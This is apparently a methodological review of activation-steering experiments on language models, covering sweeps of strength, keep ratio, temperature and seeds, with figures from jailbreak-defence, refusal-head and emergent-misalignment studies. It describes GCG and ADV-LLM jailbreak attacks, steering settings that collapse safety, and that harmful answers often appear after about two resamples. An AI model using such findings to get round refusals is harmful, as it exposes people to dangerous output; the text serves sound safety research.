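| Strength | Resistant prompt (s = 0.2) | Reversed prompt (s = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 23% | 2% |
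| 8 | 40% | 0.2% |

As strength increases, results slowly improve on the resistant prompt and get worse on the reversed one. At strength 1, the two prompts would be hard to tell apart from the answers alone, because the probabilities are 14% and 8%.

Real models don't respond linearly to strong steering, so its effects have to be measured by experiment. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, sample the strength from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector. On ten behaviours from the collection that Tan and colleagues used, the selected strengths were mostly between 3 and 4.

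Steering still failed on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference on these prompts, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. Becker and colleagues don't say how many of the shifts were in the intended direction. Even if all of them were, steering that so often spoils the text would hardly count as a success.

A quarter is also probably too low for a vector used on the behaviour it was built for. For each behaviour, the main results give the best score among vectors built for several behaviours. On questions about the model's awareness that it is an AI, the best-scoring vector was one for accepting more helpful and harmless goals, which pointed partly in the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.42). The best-scoring vectors moved an average of 74% of prompts the right way, but the average for each behaviour's own vector is only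 57% to 60%, depending on which of two conflicting figures for one behaviour is correct. At least 40% of prompts therefore moved the wrong way or not at all when each behaviour's own vector was used.

Becker and colleagues also plot accuracy against the selected strength and find no upward trend. But each point represents a different behaviour, so the plot can't show what would happen if one behaviour were steered more strongly. Testing that requires running the same prompts at several strengths. If a prompt's logit difference falls at every small strength, there is little reason to expect a large strength to help.

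### What an average depends on

Suppose steering is meant to make a model correct users who are wrong, and without steering it does so 20% of the time on every prompt. The researcher tests it on 100 prompts. On 80 of them, all about mathematics, the rate rises to 60%. On the other 20, all about politics, it falls to 5%. The mean is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

so the intervention seems to have more than doubled the rate of corrections. But if her users ask 20 questions about mathematics for every 80 about politics, the mean is

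0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

which is lower than without steering. The model, the vector, the strength and the effect on each prompt are all the same as before. In general, if a share w of the prompts is about mathematics, the mean after steering is 5% + 55% × w, and steering helps on average only when w is above 27%.

Even the sign of the average effect can depend on the scale. A rise from 20% to 60% on prompts about mathematics adds 1.79 to the logit difference, and a fall from 20% to 5% on the other prompts subtracts 1.56. If 40% of the prompts are about mathematics, the mean probability rises from 20% to 27%, but the mean logit difference falls by 0.22. Average steerability, which uses logit differences, could therefore make an intervention look harmful when the average probability makes it look helpful. The two averages disagree whenever between 27% and 47% of the prompts are about mathematics.

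The average effect is still the right summary when the test prompts are a fair sample of the prompts users will send and a gain on one prompt makes up for an equal loss on another. It suits someone who wants to predict how many wrong claims the model will correct next month, for example. It is also much easier to estimate than the effect on any one prompt.

Those conditions often don't hold. The mix of prompts may be unknown or change, and if steering makes a model agree with people about a dangerous dose of medicine, correcting them more often about arithmetic doesn't make up for it. The researcher should then report the result for each prompt family separately, including the worst one. Readers can combine these results for any mix they expect, which they can't do with the 49%.

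### Telling real reversals from noise

A researcher has to rule out chance before concluding that steering has the reverse of its intended effect on a prompt. Suppose the model corrects the user half the time on every prompt and steering has no effect. If she samples one answer with steering and one without for each prompt, about a quarter of the prompts will seem to improve and another quarter to reverse.

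Tan et al. and Braun et al. avoided this problem by reading the logits directly, which involves no sampling. But they counted any negative value as a reversal, even though a change of −0.01 in a logit difference makes no practical difference to the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues generated one answer per prompt with greedy decoding. This removes the randomness of sampling, but weak steering can still change an early word and, with it, the rest of the reasoning. On Gemma-3 4B, with the professor's cue on GPQA, the model started mentioning the cue on 13% of prompts and stopped on 11%. These nearly offsetting changes might be real effects in opposite directions, or they might just come from prompts on which the model was nearly undecided. Repeating the same greedy run wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because it would usually give the same answer.

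Sampling several answers per prompt helps identify real reversals. If a prompt gets 12 corrections in 20 answers without steering and 4 in 20 with it, the reversal is probably real. But among hundreds of prompts, a few will show a drop like this by chance. The researcher can sample new answers to the prompts that seem to have reversed, with and without steering. Most of the drops caused by chance should then disappear, leaving the real reversals. She can also compare two sets of unsteered answers to see how many apparent reversals chance alone produces.

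### Telling real reversals from answer-letter bias

More samples won't remove a bias towards a letter, because it affects every sample in the same way. Subtracting the unsteered logit difference from the steered one cancels a model's ordinary bias towards one letter, but Tan and colleagues found another kind that remains. For some behaviours, the vector moved the model more easily towards the matching answer when that answer was A, and for others when it was B. This happened even though they had randomised the order of the options when building the vectors.

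Asking each question with its options in both orders separates steering's effect on the behaviour from its effect on the preference for A. Suppose the first effect adds s to the logit difference between the matching option and the other option, and the second adds b to the logit difference between A and B. The matching option's logit difference then changes by s + b when that option is A and by s − b when it is B. The average of these two changes is s, and half their difference (the first minus the second) is b.

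| Change when the match is A | Change when the match is B | Behaviour effect (s) | Letter effect (b) | What steering does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +1 | +2 | Works, but also favours A |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | Only favours A |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | Reverses the behaviour |

In the first row, a researcher who asked the question only with the match at B would wrongly record a reversal. If every question in a data set were like this one, with the match placed at A or B at random, half would seem to reverse even though steering works on all of them. This may explain some of the reversal rates near 50%, but it can't explain all of them, because in many data sets the letters explained only a small part of the variation between questions.

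Many of the questions also have "Yes" and "No" as their options, and Tan and colleagues found that vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". Swapping the letters doesn't remove this bias, because "Yes" is still the matching answer, so the researcher also has to rewrite the statement. If the original asks whether the model would say "I want to avoid being shut down", the rewritten one could use "I don't mind being shut down", so that "No" matches the same behaviour. With both letter orders, that makes four versions of each question. If the logit difference falls clearly in all four, neither the letter nor the word can explain it, and steering does reverse the behaviour on that question.

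## How much of the model to change: keep ratio and strength swept together

Most of the interventions so far change every number in an activation, though many of those numbers may have little to do with the target behaviour. Editing only the relevant ones might cause fewer side effects, but it requires choosing a keep ratio as well as a strength, and the best value of each depends on the other.

### Choosing which parts to edit

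The usual way to make an intervention sparse is to score each part of the model and edit only the top-scoring share. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that uses this method to defend models against adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). It finds the direction in which activations vary most across a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, then scores each dimension by the absolute size of its entry in that direction. It keeps the top 5% of dimensions, sets the other entries to zero, and adds α times the result to the activation at the last token of the prompt.

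Neurons need a different score. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) edits neurons to change a model's personality, for example to make it more extraverted. It selects a neuron if its average activation differs a lot between prompts with a high and a low level of the trait, and if that difference is also large compared with the neuron's normal variation. The first test determines nearly all of the selection, since in the layers plotted, the second removed at most about 4% of the neurons that had passed the first.

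Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, work mainly with attention heads. They use 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as a request about making a bomb and the same request about making a model. Detection heads attend much more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. Refusal heads have outputs that point most strongly in the direction that separates refusals from helpful answers. Chu and colleagues multiply the output of the top heads by a fixed factor. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, a factor of 2 adds one extra copy of a head's normal output, and a factor of 4 adds three.

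The selection can also be learned. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes LinEAS, a method that trains a scale and a shift for every activation in the steered layers and penalizes any scale or shift that changes the activation. A larger penalty leaves fewer activations changed, so the researcher sets the penalty and finds out the keep ratio after training.

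### Dropping parts also weakens the edit

The vector (3, 2, 1, 1) has length √(9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 3.87. Keeping only the largest half of its entries gives (3, 2, 0, 0), which has length 3.61, or 93% of the original. The sparse edit is therefore also slightly weaker at the same α.

How much length the vector loses depends on how similar its entries are in size. When all entries are equal, the share of the length that remains is the square root of the keep ratio, so keeping half of (2, 2, 2, 2) leaves only 71%, and keeping 5% of the dimensions leaves 22%. Shen and colleagues found that a few entries of their safety directions were much larger than the rest, so keeping the top 5% would leave more than 22%, but the amount can differ between layers, models and behaviours.

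Suppose the sycophancy researcher keeps 5% of her vector, leaves α at 4, and sees a smaller effect than before. She may have dropped dimensions that matter, or she may just be steering too weakly. To tell these apart, she can restore the length by multiplying the sparse vector by

‖v‖ / ‖v_sparse‖

which is 3.87 / 3.61 = 1.07 in the first example. Raising α from 4 to 4.3 would do the same. If she scales her vector to length 1 after dropping dimensions, this happens automatically. If she scales it before, as in *Jailbreak Antidote*, it doesn't.

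Length matching has its own drawback, because it pushes the remaining dimensions harder. For a vector with equal entries and a keep ratio of 5%, each surviving entry becomes about 4.5 times as large, so it's worth running the sparse vector both with and without length matching. Edits that multiply the output of heads have no single vector to rescale, but a researcher can measure how far each edit moves the activations and compare edits that move them equally far.

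### Comparing edits that have the same effect

Another solution is to sweep the strength at every keep ratio, then compare settings that produce the same amount of the intended effect. Shen and colleagues did this, measuring the share of jailbreak attempts the model resisted and its helpfulness on ordinary requests. They defined helpfulness as how often a judge model preferred the defended model's answers to the undefended model's, so 50% means no change.

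At a given strength, editing every dimension reduced helpfulness sharply, editing 5% reduced it much less, and editing 0.5% barely improved safety. But across a range of strengths on Llama 3.1 8B, editing 5% and editing 100% gave nearly identical trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. The difference in vector length probably explains both findings. The full vector is longer, so it reduces helpfulness more at the same α, but a lower α can make up for that. On this model, at least, much of the apparent benefit of sparsity may have come from making a smaller edit.

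Keeping the top-ranked dimensions usually gave a better trade-off than keeping the same number chosen at random. With 5% of dimensions kept and the strength adjusted for each model, Llama 3 8B resisted 99.4% of attacks, up from 68.9%, and its helpfulness score was 53%. Gemma 2 9B improved from 54.5% to 78.1%, but its helpfulness score was 47.4%, so the defence made it slightly less helpful.

LinEAS provides better evidence that editing a small share of activations can be enough. Rodríguez and colleagues trained it to make Qwen-7B less toxic, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, and repeated the sweep of penalties with three random seeds. When the share of activations edited fell from nearly all to about 1%, toxicity stayed about as low, while MMLU accuracy and the prediction of ordinary text improved. A weaker effect can't explain this improvement, because the effect on toxicity was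 about the same.

However, sparsity could prevent little damage, because editing nearly everything had lowered MMLU accuracy only from 74.3% to 73.6%. The same edit had cut toxic answers on the harder of two tests from 25% to 15%.

The penalty's effect also depended on the length of training. The 1% result comes from runs of 1,000 training steps. With 100 steps, a strong penalty left the model almost as toxic as before, and with 10,000 steps, its general abilities suffered. The penalty removes some changes and shrinks the rest, which is another reason a sparser edit is weaker. The standard remedy is to train the remaining changes a little longer without the penalty, but Rodríguez and colleagues tried this and saw no improvement.

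### Too few neurons or too weak a push?

Zheng and colleagues varied strength and keep ratio one at a time on Llama 3 8B. They tested five strengths with 0.5% of neurons, then five keep ratios at strength 1.0. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for the trait and for fluency. The table shows averages over five personality traits.

| Keep ratio | Strength | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
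| 0.5% | 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Based on the trait score alone, strength 1.2 would be the best choice, but Zheng and colleagues recommend 0.8 to 1.0 because fluency drops quickly above that. These results are averages, and individual traits differ widely. At strength 1.5, the extraversion score fell to 6.20 and the fluency of those answers to 2.67, while the agreeableness score was still rising, at 9.51, with a fluency of 8.74.

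The paper concludes that 0.1% of neurons is too few and that 0.5% gives the best balance. The second sweep can't show that 0.1% is too few, because the strength wasn't increased to make up for the dropped neurons. With 0.1% of neurons at strength 1.0, the scores are 7.55 and 9.90. Judging by the results for 0.5% of neurons at strengths 0.5 and 0.8, a strength of about 0.6 would probably give almost the same scores. So 0.1% of neurons may be enough at a higher strength.

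The results for large shares are also ambiguous. At strength 1.0, changing 3% of neurons instead of 0.5% lowered the extraversion score from 8.39 to 7.22 and fluency from 9.20 to 5.16. Too much strength had the same effect on this trait, so the larger set might have done better at a lower strength.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a variant that multiplies each neuron's push by a weight between 0.75 and 1, with more weight for neurons that separate the trait more clearly. At strength 1.5, its fluency was 6.58, compared with 5.42 for the unweighted version, which they interpret as greater robustness. But weights below 1 also weaken the edit, so the unweighted version would probably reach similar trait and fluency scores at a strength between 1.3 and 1.4.

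Sparse edits can still damage other abilities. Editing 0.5% of neurons at strength 0.8 lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from a baseline of 75%. The average drop was 10 points when the edit increased a personality trait and 5 points when it reduced one. Increasing neuroticism caused the largest drop, 19 points.

### A bad combination that separate sweeps miss

Suppose the sycophancy researcher measures how often her model corrects a user who is wrong. This invented table gives the percentage for every combination of three strengths and three keep ratios.

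| Keep ratio | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 62 | 70 |
| 3% | 60 | 78 | 35 |
| 5% | 71 | 40 | 8 |

She starts with a keep ratio of 1% and a strength of α = 2. Changing only the strength, she finds 6 is best. Changing only the keep ratio, she finds 5% is best. When she combines these two values, the model corrects users only 8% of the time, although it did so at least 50% of the time at every setting she had tested.

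She could instead fix α = 6 after the first sweep and then vary the keep ratio. That avoids the bad combination, because a keep ratio of 1% is best at α = 6, but she ends up with a result of 70% and misses the 78% in the middle. If she varies the keep ratio first, she ends up with 71%. At the least, she should test the exact combination she plans to use.

### Attention heads in six models

Chu and colleagues found a real case of this. They varied the share of detection and refusal heads they changed (1%, 3% or 5% of each kind) and, separately, the factor for each kind (2, 3 or 4). They ran all 27 combinations on six models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then attacked the models with harmful requests disguised by two automatic methods, GCG and ADV-LLM, and measured the percentage of safe responses with Llama Guard.

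The next table shows Llama 3 8B under GCG with the detection factor fixed at 2. The unedited model scored 72%.

| Share of heads | Refusal factor 2 | Refusal factor 3 | Refusal factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 3% | 99 | 90 | 49 |
| 5% | 99 | 68 | 2 |

Raising the refusal factor from the top-left setting makes no difference, and increasing the share of heads helps, but doing both reduces safety to 2%. Each score comes from about 100 prompts, and repeated runs of the main settings had a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

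It's less clear what the model was doing at 2%. It may have complied with the requests or produced broken text that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, and nobody would want to use the setting in either case. The second explanation is plausible because, in a blind check of answers from the final edited models, a person rated 94% of them safe and Llama Guard rated only 78% safe.

Collapses became more common as the share of heads grew. Each share was tested with nine pairs of factors on six models, or 54 cases per share. Safety under GCG fell below the unedited model's in 4 cases with 1% of heads, 25 with 3%, and 35 with 5%.

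Combinations that look equally safe can have very different side effects. Chu and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy for three of the 27 combinations. Each cell below gives safety under GCG, then MMLU accuracy, both in percent. The headings give the detection factor, then the refusal factor.

| Model | Unedited | 3% of heads, factors 2 and 2 | 3% of heads, factors 3 and 2 | 5% of heads, factors 2 and 2 |
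|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 / 67 | 99 / 63 | 100 / 57 | 99 / 55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 / 48 | 85 / 44 | 91 / 38 | 87 / 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 59 | 84 / 55 | 88 / 48 | 89 / 52 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 / 34 | 28 / 35 | 39 / 33 | 50 / 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 / 74 | 54 / 72 | 45 / 72 | 57 / 71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 / 73 | 94 / 70 | 59 / 43 | 93 / 55 |

On Qwen3, going from 3% to 5% of heads hardly changed safety but cut MMLU accuracy from 70% to 55%. On Qwen2.5, the same change lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point.

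The best combination also depended on the model. For Guanaco, it was 5% of heads with factors of 2 and 3, which raised safety under GCG to 71%. The same setting reduced Llama 2's safety to 3% and Qwen3's to 9%.

The effect also depended on the attack. On Llama 3, editing 1% of heads with both factors at 2 raised safety from 72% to 91% under GCG but left it about the same under ADV-LLM (14% before editing, 13% after). Editing 3% of heads raised safety under ADV-LLM to 89%, a gain of 76 points over editing 1%, compared with a gain of 8 points under GCG. Testing only GCG would therefore have understated the benefit of editing more heads.

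After the joint sweep, Chu and colleagues fixed the heads at 3% and both factors at 2, then varied the share of neurons and their factor. Adding 1% of neurons at a factor of 1.5 raised Mistral's safety under ADV-LLM from 48% to 68% but reduced Llama 3's from 89% to 27%. The neurons might not have reduced Llama 3's safety if fewer heads had been amplified, but this second sweep didn't test that.

### How each study chose its settings

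The four studies differ in how they varied their settings and whether they used the same ones for every model.

| Study | How the settings varied | Data behind the choice | Same for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Heads jointly, then neurons with the heads fixed | Attacks also used in the main results | Same shares and factors, but neurons only where they helped |
| Zheng and colleagues | One at a time | The personality test also used in the main results | Sweep on one model, with a looser neuron test on the second |
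| Rodríguez and colleagues | Penalty and training steps jointly, with strength fixed | Toxicity tests also used in the main results | Sweep on one model |
| Shen and colleagues | Jointly | Preliminary experiments for the keep ratio | Keep ratio of 5% throughout, but a separate strength range for each model |

*Jailbreak Antidote* used strengths up to 0.5 for Llama 3 70B and up to 16 for Gemma 2 9B, so fixing the keep ratio doesn't make strengths comparable across models.

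Chu and colleagues ran the most demanding check of chosen settings by generating new GCG attacks against each edited model. Average safety across the six models was about 70%, compared with 43% without the edit. But Mistral fell from 87% on the original attacks to 62% on the new ones, and Guanaco fell from 45% to 18%. Some of these drops may come from choosing the settings on the original attacks. The new attacks were also harder because they targeted the edited models directly, and the results don't separate the two causes.

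The chosen edits also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful by 6 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama 2, the rate fell from 69% to 64%.

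## Temperature, random seeds and the number of samples

Many steering studies report a single run, often with one answer per prompt. How much the result would change in a second run depends on the temperature, the seeds and the number of answers per prompt.

### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how refusals vary with random seed and temperature. The models weren't steered, so the results show how much variation to expect without an intervention. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

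A prompt flips if its answers don't all get the same label. Larsen also defines a stability index:

SSI = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers)

A request with 19 refusals and one full compliance has an index of 0.95 and counts as a flip. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

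The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped among the five answers at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

About half of the average increase happens between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so even a low temperature gives quite different results from greedy decoding.

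Across all 20 answers, 24.9% of prompts flipped. That figure isn't comparable with the ones in the table, because more answers mean more chances to flip. If each answer has a 5% chance of getting a different label from the usual one, a prompt has a 23% chance of flipping in five answers and a 64% chance in 20.

Many of the flips were between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the 24.9% fell to 11.4%. Flips were also concentrated in one prompt family. Among 112 requests that mentioned copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. (The exact percentages are doubtful, because they imply more unstable prompts than the paper reports in total for any model.)

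### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, but it can still give different answers to the same prompt because the logits can vary between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. If we round to three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors handle many prompts at once and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

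Larsen considers this the likely cause but didn't test it by forcing the software to use a fixed order. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text with all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most differences in wording didn't change the label.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adds some variation, because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could give the same text two different labels. It did this for 9 of the 154 prompts on which all five of Qwen 2.5's answers were identical, and for 1 of 643 such prompts on Llama. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. Running the judge at temperature 0 would remove most of this noise, but it wouldn't correct the judge's mistakes.

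### How often a single answer misleads

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single answer's label differed from the majority label of the 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts (7.6% elsewhere in the paper). When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared single answers with the majority of five instead, the error was 1.3% at T = 0 and 9.7% at T = 1.0. Taking the majority of three answers at T = 1.0 reduced the error to 5.2%.

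These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the single answer is also counted in the majority it is compared with. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and otherwise complies. One of five sampled answers matches the majority label of the five 69% of the time, but a new answer matches it only 50% of the time.

The majority label is also the wrong standard for some purposes. If a model refuses 17 times and complies 3 times, the majority label is refusal, and a test that samples one refusal counts as correct. But somebody who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Larsen estimates that, for half of the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one full compliance, getting one would take no more than about two attempts.

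A single answer per prompt is much less of a problem for estimating an average. Some answers will make the model look safer than it is and others less safe, but over hundreds of prompts these errors mostly cancel out. A researcher needs several answers per prompt if she wants to know which prompts fail.

### Failures that a test can miss

Suppose a steered model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 5% of the time. The chance of seeing this at least once in 20 independent samples is

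1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

so 36% of the time, the researcher will see 20 good answers and no sign of a problem. She would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and 299 if it happened only 1% of the time. The samples also have to use different random draws.

Drawing more samples cannot reveal an outcome that the sampling rule excludes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the third leads to a harmful answer. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps only the first two tokens, because their probabilities already sum to 0.96, and rescales them to 0.9375 and 0.0625. The harmful answer, which had a 4% chance under plain sampling, then never appears.

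Small changes in other settings can bring the third token back. If the software applies temperature first, raising T from 1 to 1.2 changes the probabilities to about 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06. The first two now sum to less than 0.95, so the third token returns with a 6% chance. Steering can also bring it back. If a slightly higher strength adds 0.3 to the third token's logit and nothing to the others, its probability rises from 4% to 5.3% under plain sampling, but from 0% to 5.3% with top-p at 0.95. Testing only the lower strength would give a researcher no warning of this.

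Some published settings are much more restrictive. *Steering by Influence* (2026) tests whether steering reduces toxic text, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.3. With this top-p, whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.3, it's the only one that can be drawn, even at a temperature of 1.0. Much of the output will therefore be the same as under greedy decoding. These settings are a poor test of how often users who sample without top-p would see a toxic word that has a 5% chance of being drawn.

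### What greedy decoding is good for

*Fusion Steering* (2025) uses greedy decoding because it gives one reproducible output for each prompt and steering setting, apart from occasional rounding effects.

This makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose a model corrects a mistaken user half the time on each of 100 prompts, and steering does nothing. If the researcher samples one answer per prompt with steering and one without, the difference in correction rates will have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so an apparent gain of 5 points would be weak evidence of an effect. With greedy decoding and no effect, the difference would be close to zero. A gain of 5 points would then show that steering had changed the outputs on those prompts, though other prompts might not show the same gain.

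Greedy decoding can't show how likely an outcome is unless it is the top choice. If steering raises the probability of a harmful first word from 1% to 40% while a harmless word stays at 60%, the greedy output doesn't change. The reverse can also happen, as in the logit-gap example, where a small push just past the point where the top choice changes looks like complete success. Greedy runs are useful for comparing settings, but estimating the failure rate users will see requires sampling at their temperature and top-p.

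### Varying temperature and strength together

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, come closest to a joint sweep. They built a difference-of-means vector from long-term and short-term answers to planning questions, scaled it to length 1, and added it to Qwen3-32B's activations. Their main sweep tested 15 strengths at each of seven layers with greedy decoding. They then repeated seven of those strengths (0, ±8, ±32 and ±128) at every layer with temperature 0.8, top-p 1 and five answers per prompt.

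The table shows how often the model chose the long-term option on 100 test questions with steering at layer 44. The last column gives the share of sampled answers in which the software couldn't identify a choice. The percentages for T = 0.8 exclude these answers.

| Strength | Greedy | T = 0.8 | Unclear answers at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% | 6.6% |
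| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 12.2% |

Steering works in both directions at both temperatures, with a sampling error of about 2 points, estimated from the five repeats. But sampling reduced the effect of negative steering from 43 points to 34, while the effect of positive steering stayed at about 17. All three percentages moved closer to 50%, probably because sampling splits the answers on questions where the model is nearly undecided. Some of the reduction may also come from selection. Layer 44 had the largest effect in the greedy sweep, and an effect chosen because it was the largest tends to shrink when measured again.

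In a second task, the model chose between some money now and a larger sum later. Mráz and Shenk estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to have no preference. At layer 40, greedy decoding gave multiples of 8.3 at strength −128, 2.7 without steering and 1.1 at +128. Sampling at T = 0.8 gave 7.8, 3.2 and 1.2. Sampling changed the unsteered figure at least as much as the steered ones, so comparing a sampled steered run with a greedy unsteered run would misstate the effect of steering.

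Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, tested more temperatures but only one strength. At each generated token, their method, USteer, pushes the activations in the direction that most increases a measure of the model's confidence in its most likely next token, so it has no fixed vector. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with five seeds at each temperature above zero. The table gives accuracy in percent.

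| Temperature | Unsteered | Steered | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 50.94 | 54.05 | 3.11 |
| 0.2 | 50.38 | 53.55 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 50.22 | 52.22 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 47.83 | 50.37 | 2.54 |
| 1.0 | 45.44 | 48.78 | 3.34 |

The gain shows no clear trend with temperature. USteer makes the model more confident, as a lower temperature would, but this can't explain the whole gain. At T = 1.0, the model picked its most likely token at 81.1% of steps with steering and 77.6% without. Greedy decoding without steering, which always picks the most likely token, scored only 50.94%, less than steering achieved at T = 0.2 or 0.5.

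Liu and colleagues also swept the strength from 0 to 0.5, but only with greedy decoding. Accuracy rose at first and began to fall at the highest strengths. So their results don't show whether accuracy would start falling at a lower strength with T = 1.0, where the model already makes more mistakes.

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers the tense and aspect of verbs, also chose its strengths with greedy decoding. Effective strengths were between 5 and 25 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and between 100 and 250 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but greedy runs can't show whether they would work under sampling.

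The two studies that used sampling are moderately reassuring about average effects, but the combined effect of temperature and strength is still poorly measured. Mráz and Shenk tested many strengths with two decoding settings, and Liu and colleagues tested five temperatures at one strength. Neither study tested whether the model still refused harmful requests, and Larsen found many flips between refusing and complying with such requests even without steering.

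Running time is part of the reason. The sampled sweeps by Mráz and Shenk took four days and two days, about twice as long as the greedy ones, despite covering fewer strengths. Questions with one-token answers, however, don't need sampling. A single run at each strength gives the logits, and applying a softmax to the logits divided by T gives the answer's probability at any temperature T. Longer answers still require sampling, because each token depends on the ones before it.

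### One strength and one seed

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, varied many settings but not the seeds. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to become harmful on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code. For each one, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's, added the resulting vector to the original model, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. On Qwen3.5-27B, the share of these answers rose from 0% to 23.3% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and from 0% to 35.3% on the 300 requests in HEx-PHI.

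The main comparisons all use strength 3, one fine-tuning seed, one generation seed and one answer per prompt. The appendices vary the strength, the layers, the amount of fine-tuning and the number of directions in the vector, but they don't vary either seed or test any benchmark at two temperatures. StrongREJECT answers are sampled at T = 1.0 and HEx-PHI answers are decoded greedily, but the two benchmarks also differ in prompts and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of temperature.

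The strength sweep shows why testing at a single strength can mislead. With the vector added at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The share fell to 0% because only 4 of the model's 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent, not because the model had become safe. The peak may lie at a different strength in each of the six models, so comparing them all at strength 3 doesn't show which is most vulnerable.

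Two of the paper's results also differ without explanation. For Qwen3.5-27B at strength 3 and layers 22 to 25, the main results give 23.3% on StrongREJECT, or 73 answers, while the layer comparison gives 33.5%, or 105 answers. The two runs appear to use the same settings. If only their random draws differed, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so something else probably changed, such as the fine-tuned model behind the vector.

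This matters for the claim that steering does more harm than the fine-tuning it came from. On this model and benchmark, fine-tuning scored 19.8%, only 3.5 points below steering, and the two steered results differ by much more than that. The broader finding is more secure because steering scored higher than fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, often by a wide margin, and separate runs of the unsteered Qwen3.5-27B never produced more than one coherent harmful answer on StrongREJECT.

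### Samples, prompts and rebuilt interventions

A steering result can change when the model samples different answers, the researcher uses different prompts, or she rebuilds the intervention. To measure each source of variation, she needs to repeat the step that causes it. She can rebuild a trained intervention with a new training seed. A difference-of-means vector has no training seed but depends on the examples used to compute it, so she can rebuild it from a new random selection of examples.

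Suppose she tests B versions of an intervention on the same N prompts, with K answers per prompt from each version. If the three sources are independent, the variance of her average score is approximately

σ_v² / B + σ_p² / N + σ_s² / (B · N · K)

where σ_v is the standard deviation between versions, σ_p between prompts, and σ_s between answers to the same prompt. The table uses 300 prompts and invented standard deviations of 5, 30 and 40 percentage points.

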